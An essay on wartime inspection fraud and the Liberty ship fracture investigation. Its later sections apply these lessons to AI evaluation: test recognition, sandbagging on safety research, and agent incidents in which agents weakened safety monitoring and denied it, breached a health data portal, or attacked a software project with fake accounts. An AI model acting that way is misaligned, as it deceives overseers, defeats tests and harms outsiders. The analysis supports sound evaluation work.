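Other employees described how they faked the tests. Robert Kinnard said he had "pulled up" tensile results on instructions, recording a strength inside the specification when the machine had measured one outside it. Michael Tarella, a general foreman, estimated that about 5 percent of all tests had fake recordings. McConnell and his assistant admitted doing this for steel that was close to the limit, and said the adjustment could be as much as 2,000 pounds. That is only about 3 percent of the strength of ship plate, but the shipyards did not know about it, so they were buying steel to a lower limit than their contracts specified.

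Irene Pasternak, who kept the book of chemical analyses, explained that men in the mill who did not know what a heat number was often copied it wrongly, so a plate could arrive with a number that had no analysis. If the inspector would not believe it was a copying error, she followed her supervisor's advice and made up an analysis, which she marked with an F for "fake." She also replaced real analyses that fell outside the specification with invented ones that met it, which hid failures rather than clerical mistakes about steel that may have been good.

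Truman and other members argued that senior executives should have become suspicious when the works had so few rejections. Steelmaking varies, and the magazine's own editorial called it natural for some heats to fall short. If 2 percent of plates normally miss the specification, the chance of 300 in a row passing is about one in 430, so an executive who saw a record like that should have suspected the testing.

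J. Lester Perry, the president of Carnegie-Illinois, said that a few people who knew how good the steel was had honestly believed the plates would pass and "grew lax under the pressure" of heavy production. He also brought an expert to deny that one of the company's plates had caused the tanker *Schenectady* to break in two that January. Benjamin Fairless, the president of U.S. Steel, told the senators that the faking had been unnecessary, since the mill could have telephoned the customer and asked whether he would take the plate anyway. That seems right, and it suggests the employees were mainly trying to save time. Perry may also have been right about what they believed, but the buyers wanted the tests in case the mill's people were wrong about their own steel.

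Carnegie Steel, a forerunner of the company, had made a similar defense in 1894, when the House Naval Affairs Committee investigated armor plate it had sold to the Navy. Rudolph Halley, a lawyer on Truman's staff, summarized the findings in a memorandum, *Investigation of Carnegie Steel Company by House Naval Affairs Committee*. Employees had secretly stretched the specimens to make them seem stronger in the test, and had substituted pieces of other plates for the ones government inspectors had chosen. They had also tampered with the testing machine and plugged cavities in the armor. They largely admitted this but maintained that every plate the Navy had paid for met the contract. Halley noted that the company was now telling the Truman Committee much the same thing.

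In May 1943 a federal grand jury accused Carnegie-Illinois of destroying test reports on the night of 17 March, a few days before the hearing, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Destruction of Records* (1943). A year later a Pittsburgh jury acquitted the company of falsely certifying tests, and the judge directed an acquittal on the charge of destroying records. In a statement on 23 May 1944, the company said it had traced the true heat number of the steel in every count and proved that the metal had passed genuine tests. Perry added that no witness, before the committee or in court, had testified that the company ever supplied a defective plate.

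Dye's signed statement about laminated plates is hard to reconcile with that last claim, though he seems not to have tied it to any particular plate. The company's evidence was enough for the jury to acquit on the counts that went to trial. The acquittal does not cancel what McConnell and Pasternak admitted, and it covers only the plates named in the indictment. By 1944 most of the other plates were parts of ships and could not easily be tested again. Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* lists among the committee's findings that the company "sold faulty slabs," which goes further than the evidence. The Truman Committee (1943) was more careful in the title of its seven-page report, which referred to "faking of inspections of steel plate."

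Even a genuine tensile test might not have settled Dye's complaint. A lamination, or split inside the plate, usually runs parallel to the surface and to the direction of the pull, so a laminated strip can still reach the required strength. A pass would have shown that the strip could bear the load along its length, but very little about whether the plate was split inside.

### Anaconda's cable

On 21 December 1942 a federal grand jury at Fort Wayne, Indiana, indicted the Anaconda Wire and Cable Company and five of its officials over about $6 million of war contracts. *Charges of Conspiracy* (1942), a cable printed in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard, lists the main accusations. They were that employees had moved inspection labels from approved wire to untested wire, and that they had secretly fitted a device to the machine that measured insulation, which let them make inferior cable pass while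 government inspectors were using the machine.

The Army restricted Anaconda's wire to maneuvers. Half of what the company shipped to the Soviet Union was defective, according to Defense Media Network, and the Soviet government officially protested. If half of a shipment is bad, a random sample of ten reels will include at least one bad reel 99.9 percent of the time, so bad luck in sampling almost certainly doesn't explain how the cable passed inspection. The customers' complaints also gave prosecutors evidence they lacked at the Irvin Works.

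According to Time, in June 1943 the company paid the maximum fine of $10,000 plus costs, five officials paid less, and three of them received suspended jail sentences. The company's fine was only about a sixth of 1 percent of the value of the contracts. A second case, over a plant in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, went to a judge in Providence the following winter.

Private informers hoped to recover more. Moses Sherr sued Anaconda two days after the indictment, according to Judge Leibell's opinion in the case. Herman Cogan, a Chicago lawyer with no reported inside knowledge, sued Carnegie-Illinois as soon as the Irvin hearing ended. Congress aimed its December 1943 restrictions at suits like these.

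### Cartridges in St. Louis

The cartridge case has by far the fullest record, because the government sued for $214,878,725.12 and the 1950 trial filled more than 3,000 pages. The St. Louis plant made about 7 billion rounds during the war. More than 80,000 people worked there at one time or another, and fewer than 50 of them had made small arms ammunition before. The Army was so short of cartridges that railroads sometimes held passenger trains to load them, and in 1942 the Secretary of War wrote that there was "no time to lose" on the .50 caliber supply.

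In the spring of 1942 the plant had about 200,000 rounds without the maker's letter on the base. Ordnance counted a missing letter as a visible defect and would reject lots made up of such rounds. Two supervisors, Edward Schaller and Herbert Schmidtke, had workers put two or three boxes of them on each skid of ordinary ammunition, so that too few would turn up in the sample for the lot to fail. Schmidtke said nobody worked out the numbers. Under the plan described above, twenty skids made up entirely of unlettered rounds would fail every time. With 100 such rounds on each skid, 92 percent of the skids would pass, but using up the supply would take 2,000 skids, or about a day and a half of the plant's full output. The supervisors had far more than 100 put on each skid, so Ordnance must have allowed more defects of this kind than that plan does.

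This kind of mixing takes advantage of the buyer's tolerance, but the sample still accurately reflects the share of unlettered rounds in the skid. Other workers did worse by adding ammunition after the inspector had taken the sample. Ronald May, a packing supervisor, said that they kept a skid of unlettered rounds across the aisle and fed in a box or two once the inspector had moved on. Others packed rounds that Ordnance had rejected. Guy Pender had orders to watch for the inspectors and to move nothing from the reject area while they were there.

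The reason was often petty. Lots had to contain exactly 100,000 or 200,000 rounds, and when spilled boxes and packing samples left them short, foremen filled the gap with whatever was at hand. The quantities could still be large. Charles Hamilton, an employee whom the judge thought eccentric but truthful, kept a diary of dates, quantities and lot numbers, and one entry for August 1942 lists 1.8 million rounds. John Grubbs refused an order to move boxes past the Ordnance man, and he and three other workers reported it. By the time Ordnance looked for the boxes, the packers had sealed them.

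Some rejected ammunition went back to inspection until it passed. A worker named Septowski said that he put new cards on more than 70 skids that Ordnance had marked down, then returned them: "I kept running through until they were all gone." A skid with 5 percent defects has a 12 percent chance of passing on any one sample. If nobody removes the bad rounds and Ordnance draws a fresh sample each time, its chance of passing at least once is 22 percent in two tries, 47 percent in five and 72 percent in ten. From August 1942 the rules let the plant rework a downgraded skid and submit it as Grade A once more. Resubmitting a skid was harmless if the plant had really reworked it, and the judge pointed out that Septowski could not know what others had done to the skids before he handled them.

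Ordnance's inspectors resisted pressure to pass rejected ammunition. When Schaller took over inspection in one building, he told the chief Ordnance inspector there that they could "get together on dinners, drinks, women" if more of it passed. The inspector replied that Schaller could have all the Grade A he wanted by getting the ammunition within tolerance.

Judge Rubey Hulen decided the case early in 1951, though the published opinion is dated November 1950. For most of the charges he required proof that particular cartridges were defective, that Ordnance had accepted them and that the government had paid for them, and he refused to infer any of these from the others. He found that employees had knowingly packed ammunition that Ordnance had never inspected, and said this "went to the very heart" of how the plant made and delivered its goods. But he found no evidence that those rounds would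 not fire, or that anyone above the level of a single building had known.

The company escaped liability because of a clause in its contract. John Olin, the president of its parent company, had insisted in 1940 that it be liable only for personal failures by its corporate officers or by managers of the plant as a whole. The Eighth Circuit upheld the clause in August 1952 in *United States v. United States Cartridge Co*. The judges wrote that the government's argument might have been unanswerable against an ordinary contractor, but that this was "an unusual arrangement made to meet a crisis." They said the government would have been entitled to a new trial if the clause had been invalid. No individual went to prison either. A jury acquitted five of eleven indicted employees in April 1944, and the government dropped the other cases before the civil trial.

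Hulen's standard of proof was reasonable in a suit for $215 million in fraud damages. It is a poor guide to whether the ammunition was safe, because a foreman who keeps rounds away from the inspector also prevents anyone from learning how many were bad.

Some of the rounds did fail in combat. During the African and Italian campaigns, American airmen came back with one or more guns jammed, sometimes all six. Inspectors in the field traced part of the trouble to St. Louis by the letters on the shells, which suggests that a missing letter mattered more than Schmidtke thought. But the plant may not have caused all the failures. While the trouble lasted, the airmen were getting their ammunition from British dumps, and the containers showed signs of rough handling that could have broken the sealed liners and let moisture in. After the squadrons moved to fields near Naples and began drawing on American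 dumps, they no longer found unusual numbers of bad rounds.

The Army had also made the ammunition worse. In September 1942 it ordered the plant, over the company's protest, to use brass with less copper because copper was scarce. Cracked cases appeared at once, and the Army withdrew the order about three months later. Since March 1942 it had also told the plant to skip a test that ages the metal quickly to reveal cracks that would otherwise take months to appear. A cartridge that fired perfectly in the factory's test range could still split later in its crate.

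### Clean results in AI evaluations

All copies of an AI model are identical, so it doesn't matter which one is tested. The situations people put it in vary, and an evaluation is a sample of those situations. If a model goes through 300 test situations without a failure, such as helping with a crime or damaging a user's files, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent under the 3/n rule. That may be fine for a rare kind of request, but if the situation comes up a million times a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. A company that wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

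Even the 1 percent bound is too optimistic for most evaluations. Evaluators usually write their test situations, or have another model write them, rather than drawing them at random from real use, so the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. They also tend to run each situation many times. If the 300 trials are ten scenarios run thirty times each, and the model's behavior depends mostly on the scenario, there are only about ten independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 26 percent. A published result that gives only the total number of runs can therefore be badly misleading.

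AI companies have problems similar to those in St. Louis. An outside evaluator who tests an early version of a model is sampling a batch that the company can still change before release. If developers adjust a model after each failed evaluation and run the same evaluation again, a pass on the tenth attempt is weak evidence that they fixed the problem. The adjustments may have fixed it, as when workers really sorted a skid, or they may have fixed only the tested cases. Evaluators can usually find out which by using questions the developers have not seen.

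### When the tested thing can recognize a test

In St. Louis, foremen could tell when an inspector was nearby, and that was enough to make the cartridge samples unreliable. A frontier model may be able to distort a test without anyone's help. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now common. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend, in 96 percent of cases.

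The effect on the arithmetic can be severe. Call the share of tests that a model recognizes *a*, its failure rate when it recognizes a test *f*, and its failure rate when it does not *g*. The evaluators then measure

a·f + (1 − a)·g

and what they mostly want to know is *g*. Take the worst case, in which the model never fails when it suspects a test. With *a* at 96 percent, only 12 of 300 clean trials carry any information about *g*, and the upper bound on it is 22 percent instead of 1 percent. As *a* approaches 100 percent, the evaluators learn nothing about *g* however many trials they run. More testing of the same sort does not help, because the missing information is not a matter of sample size.

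This limits what the tests can show, but it is not evidence that any model is behaving badly. A model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, in which case all 300 trials count. A model that suspects a test 96 percent of the time may also suspect one during much of its ordinary work, which would make its real behavior more like its behavior under test. However, evaluators usually notice the suspicion because the model states it, so in some of the other 4 percent of trials the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

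Anthropic's own results for the same model show how hard this is to sort out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sealed-off test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also flagged possible tests more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said made its real-world behavior harder to predict. The improvement could come from better training, better recognition of tests or both. Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, presumably flagged tests less often but had a similar rate of 3.3 percent, which is some evidence for better training.

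Knowing that a situation is real does not always improve a model's behavior either. In July 2026 Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK institute. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. So suspicion of a test does not fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. The investigation also found that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so evaluators still cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks came from the models recognizing the test.

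Inspectors at the St. Louis plant had one source of evidence that the foremen could not arrange, the ammunition's performance at the front. The closest equivalent for AI is a sample of what a model does in real work, where there is no test for it to recognize. Records of that work belong to the company, raise privacy problems, and become available only after people have started relying on the model. But for a model that recognizes almost every test, they are probably better evidence than another thousand test trials.

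### Bad work that looks like an honest try

Evaluators treat a low score on a capability test as a sign that the model lacks the ability, which is sound only if the model was trying. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it drop working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when framed as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

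OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. The company said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, and refusals would also have been easy to count. Its monitors mostly missed the poor work. The gap grew during the later stage of training, and the company did not find the exact cause.

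OpenAI could see the gap because it had two sets of matched tasks to compare. Anyone who saw only the 10 percent result would have concluded that the work was hard. A gap of that size is also easy to miss in a small test. If each graded item counts as an independent trial, evaluators need about 490 items on each side to have an 80 percent chance of telling 10 percent from 16 percent at the usual standard of significance. With 50 on each side, they would most likely not detect the difference.

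This matters most for the evaluations used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, since many of them test for the ability to do harm, and a failure is taken as a sign of safety. Nothing in OpenAI's report shows GPT-6 Astra holding back on a test of that kind. But a company that relies on a low score on such a test needs a separate reason to think the model was trying, such as its result on a matched task where it had no apparent reason to hold back.

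## Why Liberty ships cracked and how the cause was found

At about eleven at night on 16 January 1943, a few days after finishing its sea trials, the tanker *Schenectady* broke in two while tied up at Henry Kaiser's Swan Island shipyard in Portland, Oregon. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history by a British welding research organization, reports an air temperature of about 27°F, a harbor water temperature of about 39°F and a light wind. The crack ran through the deck, down both sides and through the bottom girders, with a bang that people heard a mile away. Only the bottom plating held, and the 500-foot hull folded there so that its middle rose clear of the water.

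The *Schenectady* was a T2, a different design from the Liberty ship, though writers often confuse the two. Both types had welded hulls. Riveters overlap steel plates and pin them together, while welders melt the edges of neighboring plates into one piece. Ten ships, eight of them Liberties, had already suffered serious fractures, but the *Schenectady* broke within sight of a city of half a million people.

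*Time* reported that nobody knew the cause. Bad steel was an obvious possible cause, especially after Irvin Works employees testified that March about faked plate tests. Bad welding was another, and the evidence for it was strong. Investigators found defective welds in the *Schenectady*'s critical seams. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders earned them by "slugging," which meant laying loose metal bars in a joint and covering them with a thin weld. In April 1943 a Baltimore court sent one young welder to a reformatory for eighteen months for slugging. At California Shipbuilding in Los Angeles, poorly skilled welders had passed off other people's test plates as their own. The American Bureau of Shipping, the private body whose surveyors checked the ships, had told inspectors and yards early in 1942 that finishing serviceable ships quickly mattered more than the perfection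 needed for full durability.

But neither suspected cause explained why so little force had broken the ship. According to TWI, engineers calculated the stress in the *Schenectady*'s deck at 68 newtons per square millimeter, or about 9,900 pounds per square inch. Ship plate had to hold about 60,000 in the mill's test, so the deck had split at roughly a sixth of the stress its steel was supposed to withstand.

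### How a ship breaks in calm water

Steel normally stretches before it breaks. If one spot carries too much load, the metal there stretches slightly and passes some of the load to the metal around it. Ordinary ship steel loses this ability as it gets colder. Below a temperature that differs from plate to plate, it splits suddenly with almost no stretching, a failure engineers call brittle fracture.

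Cold steel also needs a place for the crack to start. Stress in a plate flows around any opening and crowds together at sharp corners. Charles Inglis, a Cambridge engineer, worked out how much in a paper that he read to British naval architects in 1913. For an oval notch, the stress at the tip is

peak stress = σ × (1 + 2√(d/r))

where σ is the ordinary stress in the plate, *d* is the depth of the notch and *r* is the radius of its tip. A notch 4 inches deep with a tip radius of 0.04 inches raises the stress 21 times. With a tip radius of 4 inches, the stress only triples. Warm steel at a sharp tip stretches long before the stress gets that high, but cold steel may crack instead.

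Liberty ships had large cargo hatches in the deck, and the original design gave them square corners. The designers had adapted an old British plan for a riveted steamer. Square corners did less harm in a riveted ship, partly because a crack that started at one usually stopped at the edge of the plate.

A crack in a welded ship could keep going. The tip of a crack is a very sharp notch, so once a crack starts in cold steel, it needs little stress to continue, and a welded hull is a single sheet of metal from one side to the other. The Truman Committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), its report on merchant shipping, compared a riveted hull to a patchwork quilt, in which a tear stops at the end of a patch.

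### How long a crack has to be

In the 1950s George Irwin of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory worked out a way to calculate when a crack will run. Kobayashi's *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships*, a case study by a Japanese engineer, traces the whole field of fracture mechanics to these ships. Irwin's measure of how severely a crack loads the metal at its tip is σ√(πa), where *a* is the length of a crack that starts at an edge, or half the length of one in the middle of a plate. The crack runs when this quantity reaches the steel's fracture toughness, *K*, which engineers find by experiment. Solving for *a* gives the critical length:

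a = (K/σ)²/π

Round values of *K* for illustration are 30 for a brittle plate and 150 for a tough one, in thousands of pounds per square inch times the square root of an inch. They are not measurements from the *Schenectady*. At the ship's deck stress of 9.9 thousand pounds per square inch, the result for the brittle plate is (30/9.9)²/π, or 2.9 inches.

| Stress at the crack (pounds per square inch) | Critical length, brittle plate | Critical length, tough plate |
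|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 2.9 inches | 6 feet |
| 19,800 | 0.7 inches | 18 inches |
| 29,700 | 0.3 inches | 8 inches |

The formula squares both toughness and stress, so steel that is five times tougher tolerates a crack 25 times longer, and doubling the stress cuts the critical length to a quarter. A crew would notice a six-foot crack in the deck, but an inspector could easily miss a crack of less than an inch inside a bad weld at a hatch corner, and on a cold night that crack could break the ship.

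The mill's tensile test missed this danger because the mill slowly pulled an unnotched strip, usually in a warm room. The strip was also too small to behave like a whole deck. A mill could therefore run every test honestly and still ship plate that would fracture in cold weather.

### The Board of Investigation

In March 1943 another tanker, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two at the entrance to New York harbor in very moderate seas. The Coast Guard, which was responsible for the safety of merchant ships, asked for a formal inquiry. On 20 April the Secretary of the Navy created a Board of Investigation with one member each from the Navy, the Coast Guard, the Maritime Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping.

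The board was not independent in the modern sense, because two of its four members came from bodies that might share the blame. The Maritime Commission had ordered the ships and pressed the yards for speed, and the Bureau had approved the plans and inspected the work. But no shipbuilder or steelmaker sat on the board.

The Board's great advantage was its detailed records of fractures and ship deliveries. When a damaged ship reached port, a Bureau surveyor examined it, recommended a repair and decided whether the ship was still seaworthy. The Bureau, the Navy and the Maritime Commission all kept records of fractures, which the Board sorted into three groups. Group I covered ships that were lost or in immediate danger, Group II cracks that could easily become as serious, and Group III cracks in parts that mattered little to the strength of the hull. The Board also knew how many ships each yard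 had delivered, and when, so it could calculate fracture rates. By May 1944 it had recorded 679 fracture incidents on all types of welded merchant ship. More than 60 percent had happened between December and March.

It also paid for more than thirty research projects at laboratories and universities. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, studied the broken plates. In November 1943 the Coast Guard ordered that samples of any steel a yard cut from a fractured ship during repairs go to the laboratory. By mid-1947 it had received pieces from 60 ships, ranging from two inches across to nearly a ton in weight.

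*Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) describes how the laboratory found where each break had begun. A brittle crack leaves herringbone marks on the broken edge that point back to its source. Every fracture the laboratory examined had started at a notch, such as a hatch corner, an opening for a ladder or a faulty weld. In one Liberty ship, workers had cut the ladder openings by hand with a torch, and cracks about an inch long had already formed at a sharp corner on both sides of the ship.

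The laboratory then ran the Charpy test on the steel, in which a pendulum breaks a small notched bar and the machine records the energy the bar absorbs. The researchers repeated the test at different temperatures and noted the temperature at which the energy fell to 15 foot-pounds, which they called the transition temperature. They compared plates in which a crack had started with plates in which one had stopped. Both kinds had gone through the same accidents, so the plates that stopped cracks served as a natural control.

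| Plates less than ¾ inch thick | Average transition temperature | Average energy absorbed at the temperature of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Crack started here | 112°F | 5.9 foot-pounds |
| Crack stopped here | 53°F | 12.2 foot-pounds |

Thicker plates showed a smaller difference in the same direction. All 19 plates in which cracks had started had transition temperatures of 69°F or higher, and no ship was definitely known to have cracked on a day warmer than 56°F. Most of the plates had met the chemical and strength requirements under which the yards bought them. The groups were small, their ranges overlapped, and nobody knew exactly what forces had acted on each plate, but the pattern held for both thicknesses and both measures.

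Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge University, reached a similar result in Britain, which also used American-built ships. She tested plate at a range of temperatures and showed that the steel itself turned brittle in the cold, whether or not it had been welded. Riveted ships had the same steel, but their seams had hidden the problem. The Tipper test uses a notched piece as thick as the plate, which comes closer to conditions in a hull than a small bar does.

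The knowledge needed to predict the cracks mostly existed before the war. Inglis had published his work on notches thirty years earlier, and the French engineer Georges Charpy had developed his test at the start of the century. Designers and steel buyers had not connected the two, because riveted ships had given them little reason to. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, include a letter from the government's Ship Structure Committee stating that when the Maritime Commission bought the steel, nobody regarded sensitivity to notches as an important part of its quality.

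### Fixing the ships before settling the cause

Without waiting for the laboratories, the Maritime Commission ordered a round of design changes between February and April 1943, around the time the Board was forming. In May the National Bureau of Standards advised the Coast Guard to replace sharp angles with curves, and in August it suggested adding a feature to stop cracks that had already started. On 12 August, less than four months after the Board's creation, yards received instructions to fit rounded hatch corners. From February 1944 they also cut a long slot in the deck and covered it with a strap, usually riveted. The strap restored the deck's strength but left a gap that a crack could not cross.

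The straps worked, and the way they worked helped explain why the cracks spread. If each broken plate had shifted its load onto the next one and broken it in turn, a slot would not have stopped the cracks. Williams and Ellinger concluded that the cracks spread because the steel was sensitive to notches and each crack had a notch at its tip as it advanced.

The Truman Committee published the Board's figures by date of delivery. By May 1944, ships delivered by the end of June 1943 had suffered 31.9 fracture incidents per hundred ships, compared with 9.4 for ships delivered later. The older ships had spent more time at sea in winter, perhaps twice as much on average, but that would explain a ratio of about two to one, not the actual 3.4. The committee recognized this difference in exposure and still thought the newer ships were better, which seems right.

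Another comparison comes from two yards that built both standard Liberties and Liberties converted into tankers, which had extra internal walls. At Delta Shipbuilding in New Orleans, 4 of the 32 tankers had cracked, compared with 21 of the other 54 ships. At California Shipbuilding, 7 of 30 tankers had cracked, compared with 68 of 143 other ships. The tankers may have been newer on average, so the extra walls may not explain the whole difference.

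The Board was still unsure of the cause when it issued an interim report in June 1944. The report listed stresses locked into the hull by welding, the behavior of cold steel and the stiffness of welded joints as possible factors, with research under way on each. Many engineers favored locked-in stresses, reasoning that welds shrink as they cool and leave the hull under strain, which a crack would relieve. John Lyle Wilson of the American Bureau of Shipping told the Truman Committee that these stresses would disappear as a ship worked at sea, and that a ship that had cracked and been repaired should be better than before.

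The Board's final report, dated 15 July 1946, rejected this theory. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) reprints its conclusions. The Board found that the fractures came from notches combined with steel that was notch-sensitive at the temperatures where the ships sailed, and that locked-in stresses did "not contribute materially." It also found that existing specifications did not exclude such steel. This criticism applied to the American Bureau of Shipping, whose rules governed the steel and whose representative sat on the Board. The finding suggests that the members were willing to report results that embarrassed them.

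The Board allowed that bad welding played some part. According to TWI, half the fractures on the T2 tankers began in welds away from any design flaw. In the National Bureau of Standards' samples, most began at structural notches where welding was not the main cause. The two findings are compatible because a bad weld is also a notch. Careful welding could reduce the number of places where a crack might start, but it could not make the plate less brittle.

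None of this made the existing ships' steel tougher. The Ship Structure Committee, a permanent body that took over the research in 1946, called the straps "only a defensive solution." The tanker *Capitan* broke in two in December 1948 after the air temperature fell 35 degrees in twelve hours, and the *Pendleton*, a T2 like the *Schenectady*, broke in half off Cape Cod in February 1952. In the foreword to its *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation* (1990), the committee was still asking for more research and closer observation of real failures.

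### Why the published counts differ

The final report covered 4,694 welded merchant ships, of which 970, or 21 percent, had cracked somewhere. Only 25 had a complete break across the main deck or the bottom. Eight ships were lost at sea, and structural failures killed 26 people.

Other figures are in circulation, and most of them measure something else:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3.23 percent | Liberty failures reported by the American Bureau of Shipping in early 1944, probably only serious ones |
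| 20.9 percent | Liberties with a crack of any grade, from 1,655 ships in the Truman Committee's study |
| 1,441 | Separate incidents on the 970 ships, since some ships cracked more than once |
| 1,031 | The incidents that happened on Liberties |
| 132 | Major incidents between November 1942 and March 1946, according to Williams and Ellinger |

The first figure, which Time printed during the hearings, made the Liberties sound six times safer than the committee's figure did. Either figure could be reported honestly, since a crack in a railing is hardly a failure of the ship. But leaving out the small cracks removes the best early warning of large ones.

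Kobayashi writes that more than 200 Liberties sank or were damaged beyond repair, which can't be reconciled with a count of eight losses. His number probably comes from an estimate he also cites, of 233 ships that sank or had serious damage. Repair yards returned most of those to service. Some of the remaining differences arise because the ships kept cracking after the war and writers stopped counting at different dates.

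### Did haste cause the cracks?

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* (2001), the economist Peter Thompson tested the suspicion that the yards had traded quality for speed. He used records of 306 standard Liberties from California Shipbuilding to examine whether the hours of labor spent on a ship were related to later fractures, allowing for its time in service, its date of construction and the design changes of early 1943.

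As the yard cut its labor from 1.25 million hours per ship to 350,000, the estimated chance that a ship would fracture during two and a half years of service rose from almost zero to nearly one in three. Better design reduced that risk by about two-thirds, to about one in ten, for ships begun after the design changes and built in the same 350,000 hours.

Hours of labor are not quite the same thing as haste. Yards also saved labor by introducing automatic welding machines, which made faulty joints in untrained hands, so the cracks may have come from new equipment as much as from hurried workers. The study also covers only one yard, which had a bad record. The Truman Committee's comparison of yards is a useful check:

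| Yard | Liberties counted | Share that had cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanente No. 1, Richmond, California | 116 | 6.9 percent |
| Permanente No. 2, Richmond, California | 288 | 7.9 percent |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 204 | 9.8 percent |
| New England, South Portland, Maine | 104 | 22.1 percent |
| Oregon, Portland, Oregon | 284 | 32.8 percent |
| California Shipbuilding, Los Angeles | 173 | 43.4 percent |

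Permanente No. 2 held the speed record, having delivered the *Robert E. Peary* in eight days, yet it had one of the lowest cracking rates. Kaiser also ran the Oregon yard, where the rate was four times as high. The committee warned that ships sent to Alaska or the North Atlantic would crack more than ships sent to the South Pacific. Routes probably explain part of the difference between yards, though Baltimore's ships presumably often sailed in cold water and did well. Most likely, hurrying made cracks more common within a yard, while supervision and welding practice made a larger difference between yards. The Board wrote in 1944 that yards had at first disregarded planned welding procedures whenever these slowed production.

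### What the Truman Committee said about the ships

After many complaints about the cracks, the committee held hearings early in 1944 in Washington, New York, Seattle, San Francisco and Los Angeles. It also sent questionnaires to 54 companies that operated 1,419 Liberties. Most replied that the ships performed well and had suffered little more damage than expected of ships that sailed in wartime convoys and often came home nearly empty. New York News' *Liberty Ships Praised Despite Welding Flaws* (1944) reported that shipping men believed the repaired ships were stronger than before, but the Board's later findings did not support this.

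The committee added little to the science. Its report devotes pages to locked-in stresses, the theory that the Board later dropped, and endorses the Board's interim summary. The committee did more on questions the engineers had not taken up. It published each yard's record by name, held public hearings on the Oregon yard, and looked into complaints from nearly all the yards that shipbuilders had ignored specifications and that Maritime Commission inspectors could not do their jobs. It concluded that inspection often "was not as rigid and strict as it should have been," that superiors had sometimes failed to support their inspectors, and that the inspectors' pay was too low to attract experienced people. Army inspectors at Lockland had complained of much the same treatment.

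Wilson told the New York hearing that the American Bureau of Shipping had only 75 to 100 metallurgical inspectors in steel mills across the country. The New York Journal-American reported that these inspectors commonly relied on the findings of Navy inspectors, who in turn relied on the Bureau's.

The committee's firmest recommendation was that the government not use Liberties as troop or hospital ships except in a very great emergency, and then only after strengthening them and providing a convoy that could rescue the people on board. Several hundred Liberties were already carrying soldiers or prisoners, or being fitted out to do so. One Liberty, the *John P. Gaines* (the report has "Joseph"), had broken in half and sunk with the loss of 11 lives. Even without knowing exactly why the steel cracked, the committee could see that the same accident on a ship with 500 passengers could have killed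 ten times as many people, since a cargo ship had a crew of a few dozen.

It also repeated, without much scrutiny, a claim by Admiral Emory Land, the head of the Maritime Commission, that more riveted ships than Liberties had failed completely. Land admitted that the records he relied on were incomplete, and the comparison means little without the number and age of the riveted ships. He had better support for his claim that Liberties often stayed afloat after torpedo or bomb damage that would have sunk a riveted ship.

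### Investigating failures of AI systems

In 2026 AI companies had their own series of accidents that nobody could fully explain. Most involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

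Other incidents harmed outsiders, including the Hugging Face break-in, which METR investigated at OpenAI's request. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

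The UK AI Security Institute had an accident of its own in July, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left the internet connected and the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. It says no harm resulted. It then investigated, replayed the scenario with several models and published the results. In a separate assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

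Investigators can replay an AI model's failure by putting the same model back into the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail and seeing how often the failure recurs. The Board of 1943 could not break the *Schenectady* again in warmer water or with rounder corners. The institute used such replays to find that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was real. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

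For a replay, however, an investigator needs the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, the software it ran in and a full record of what it did, and the company usually holds all of these. A victim such as Hugging Face has its own server records, which can show what an intruder did but not how many other agents tried something similar elsewhere. In 1943 the evidence was a cracked deck in a public port, usually on a government-owned ship, and the Coast Guard could have pieces sent to a laboratory.

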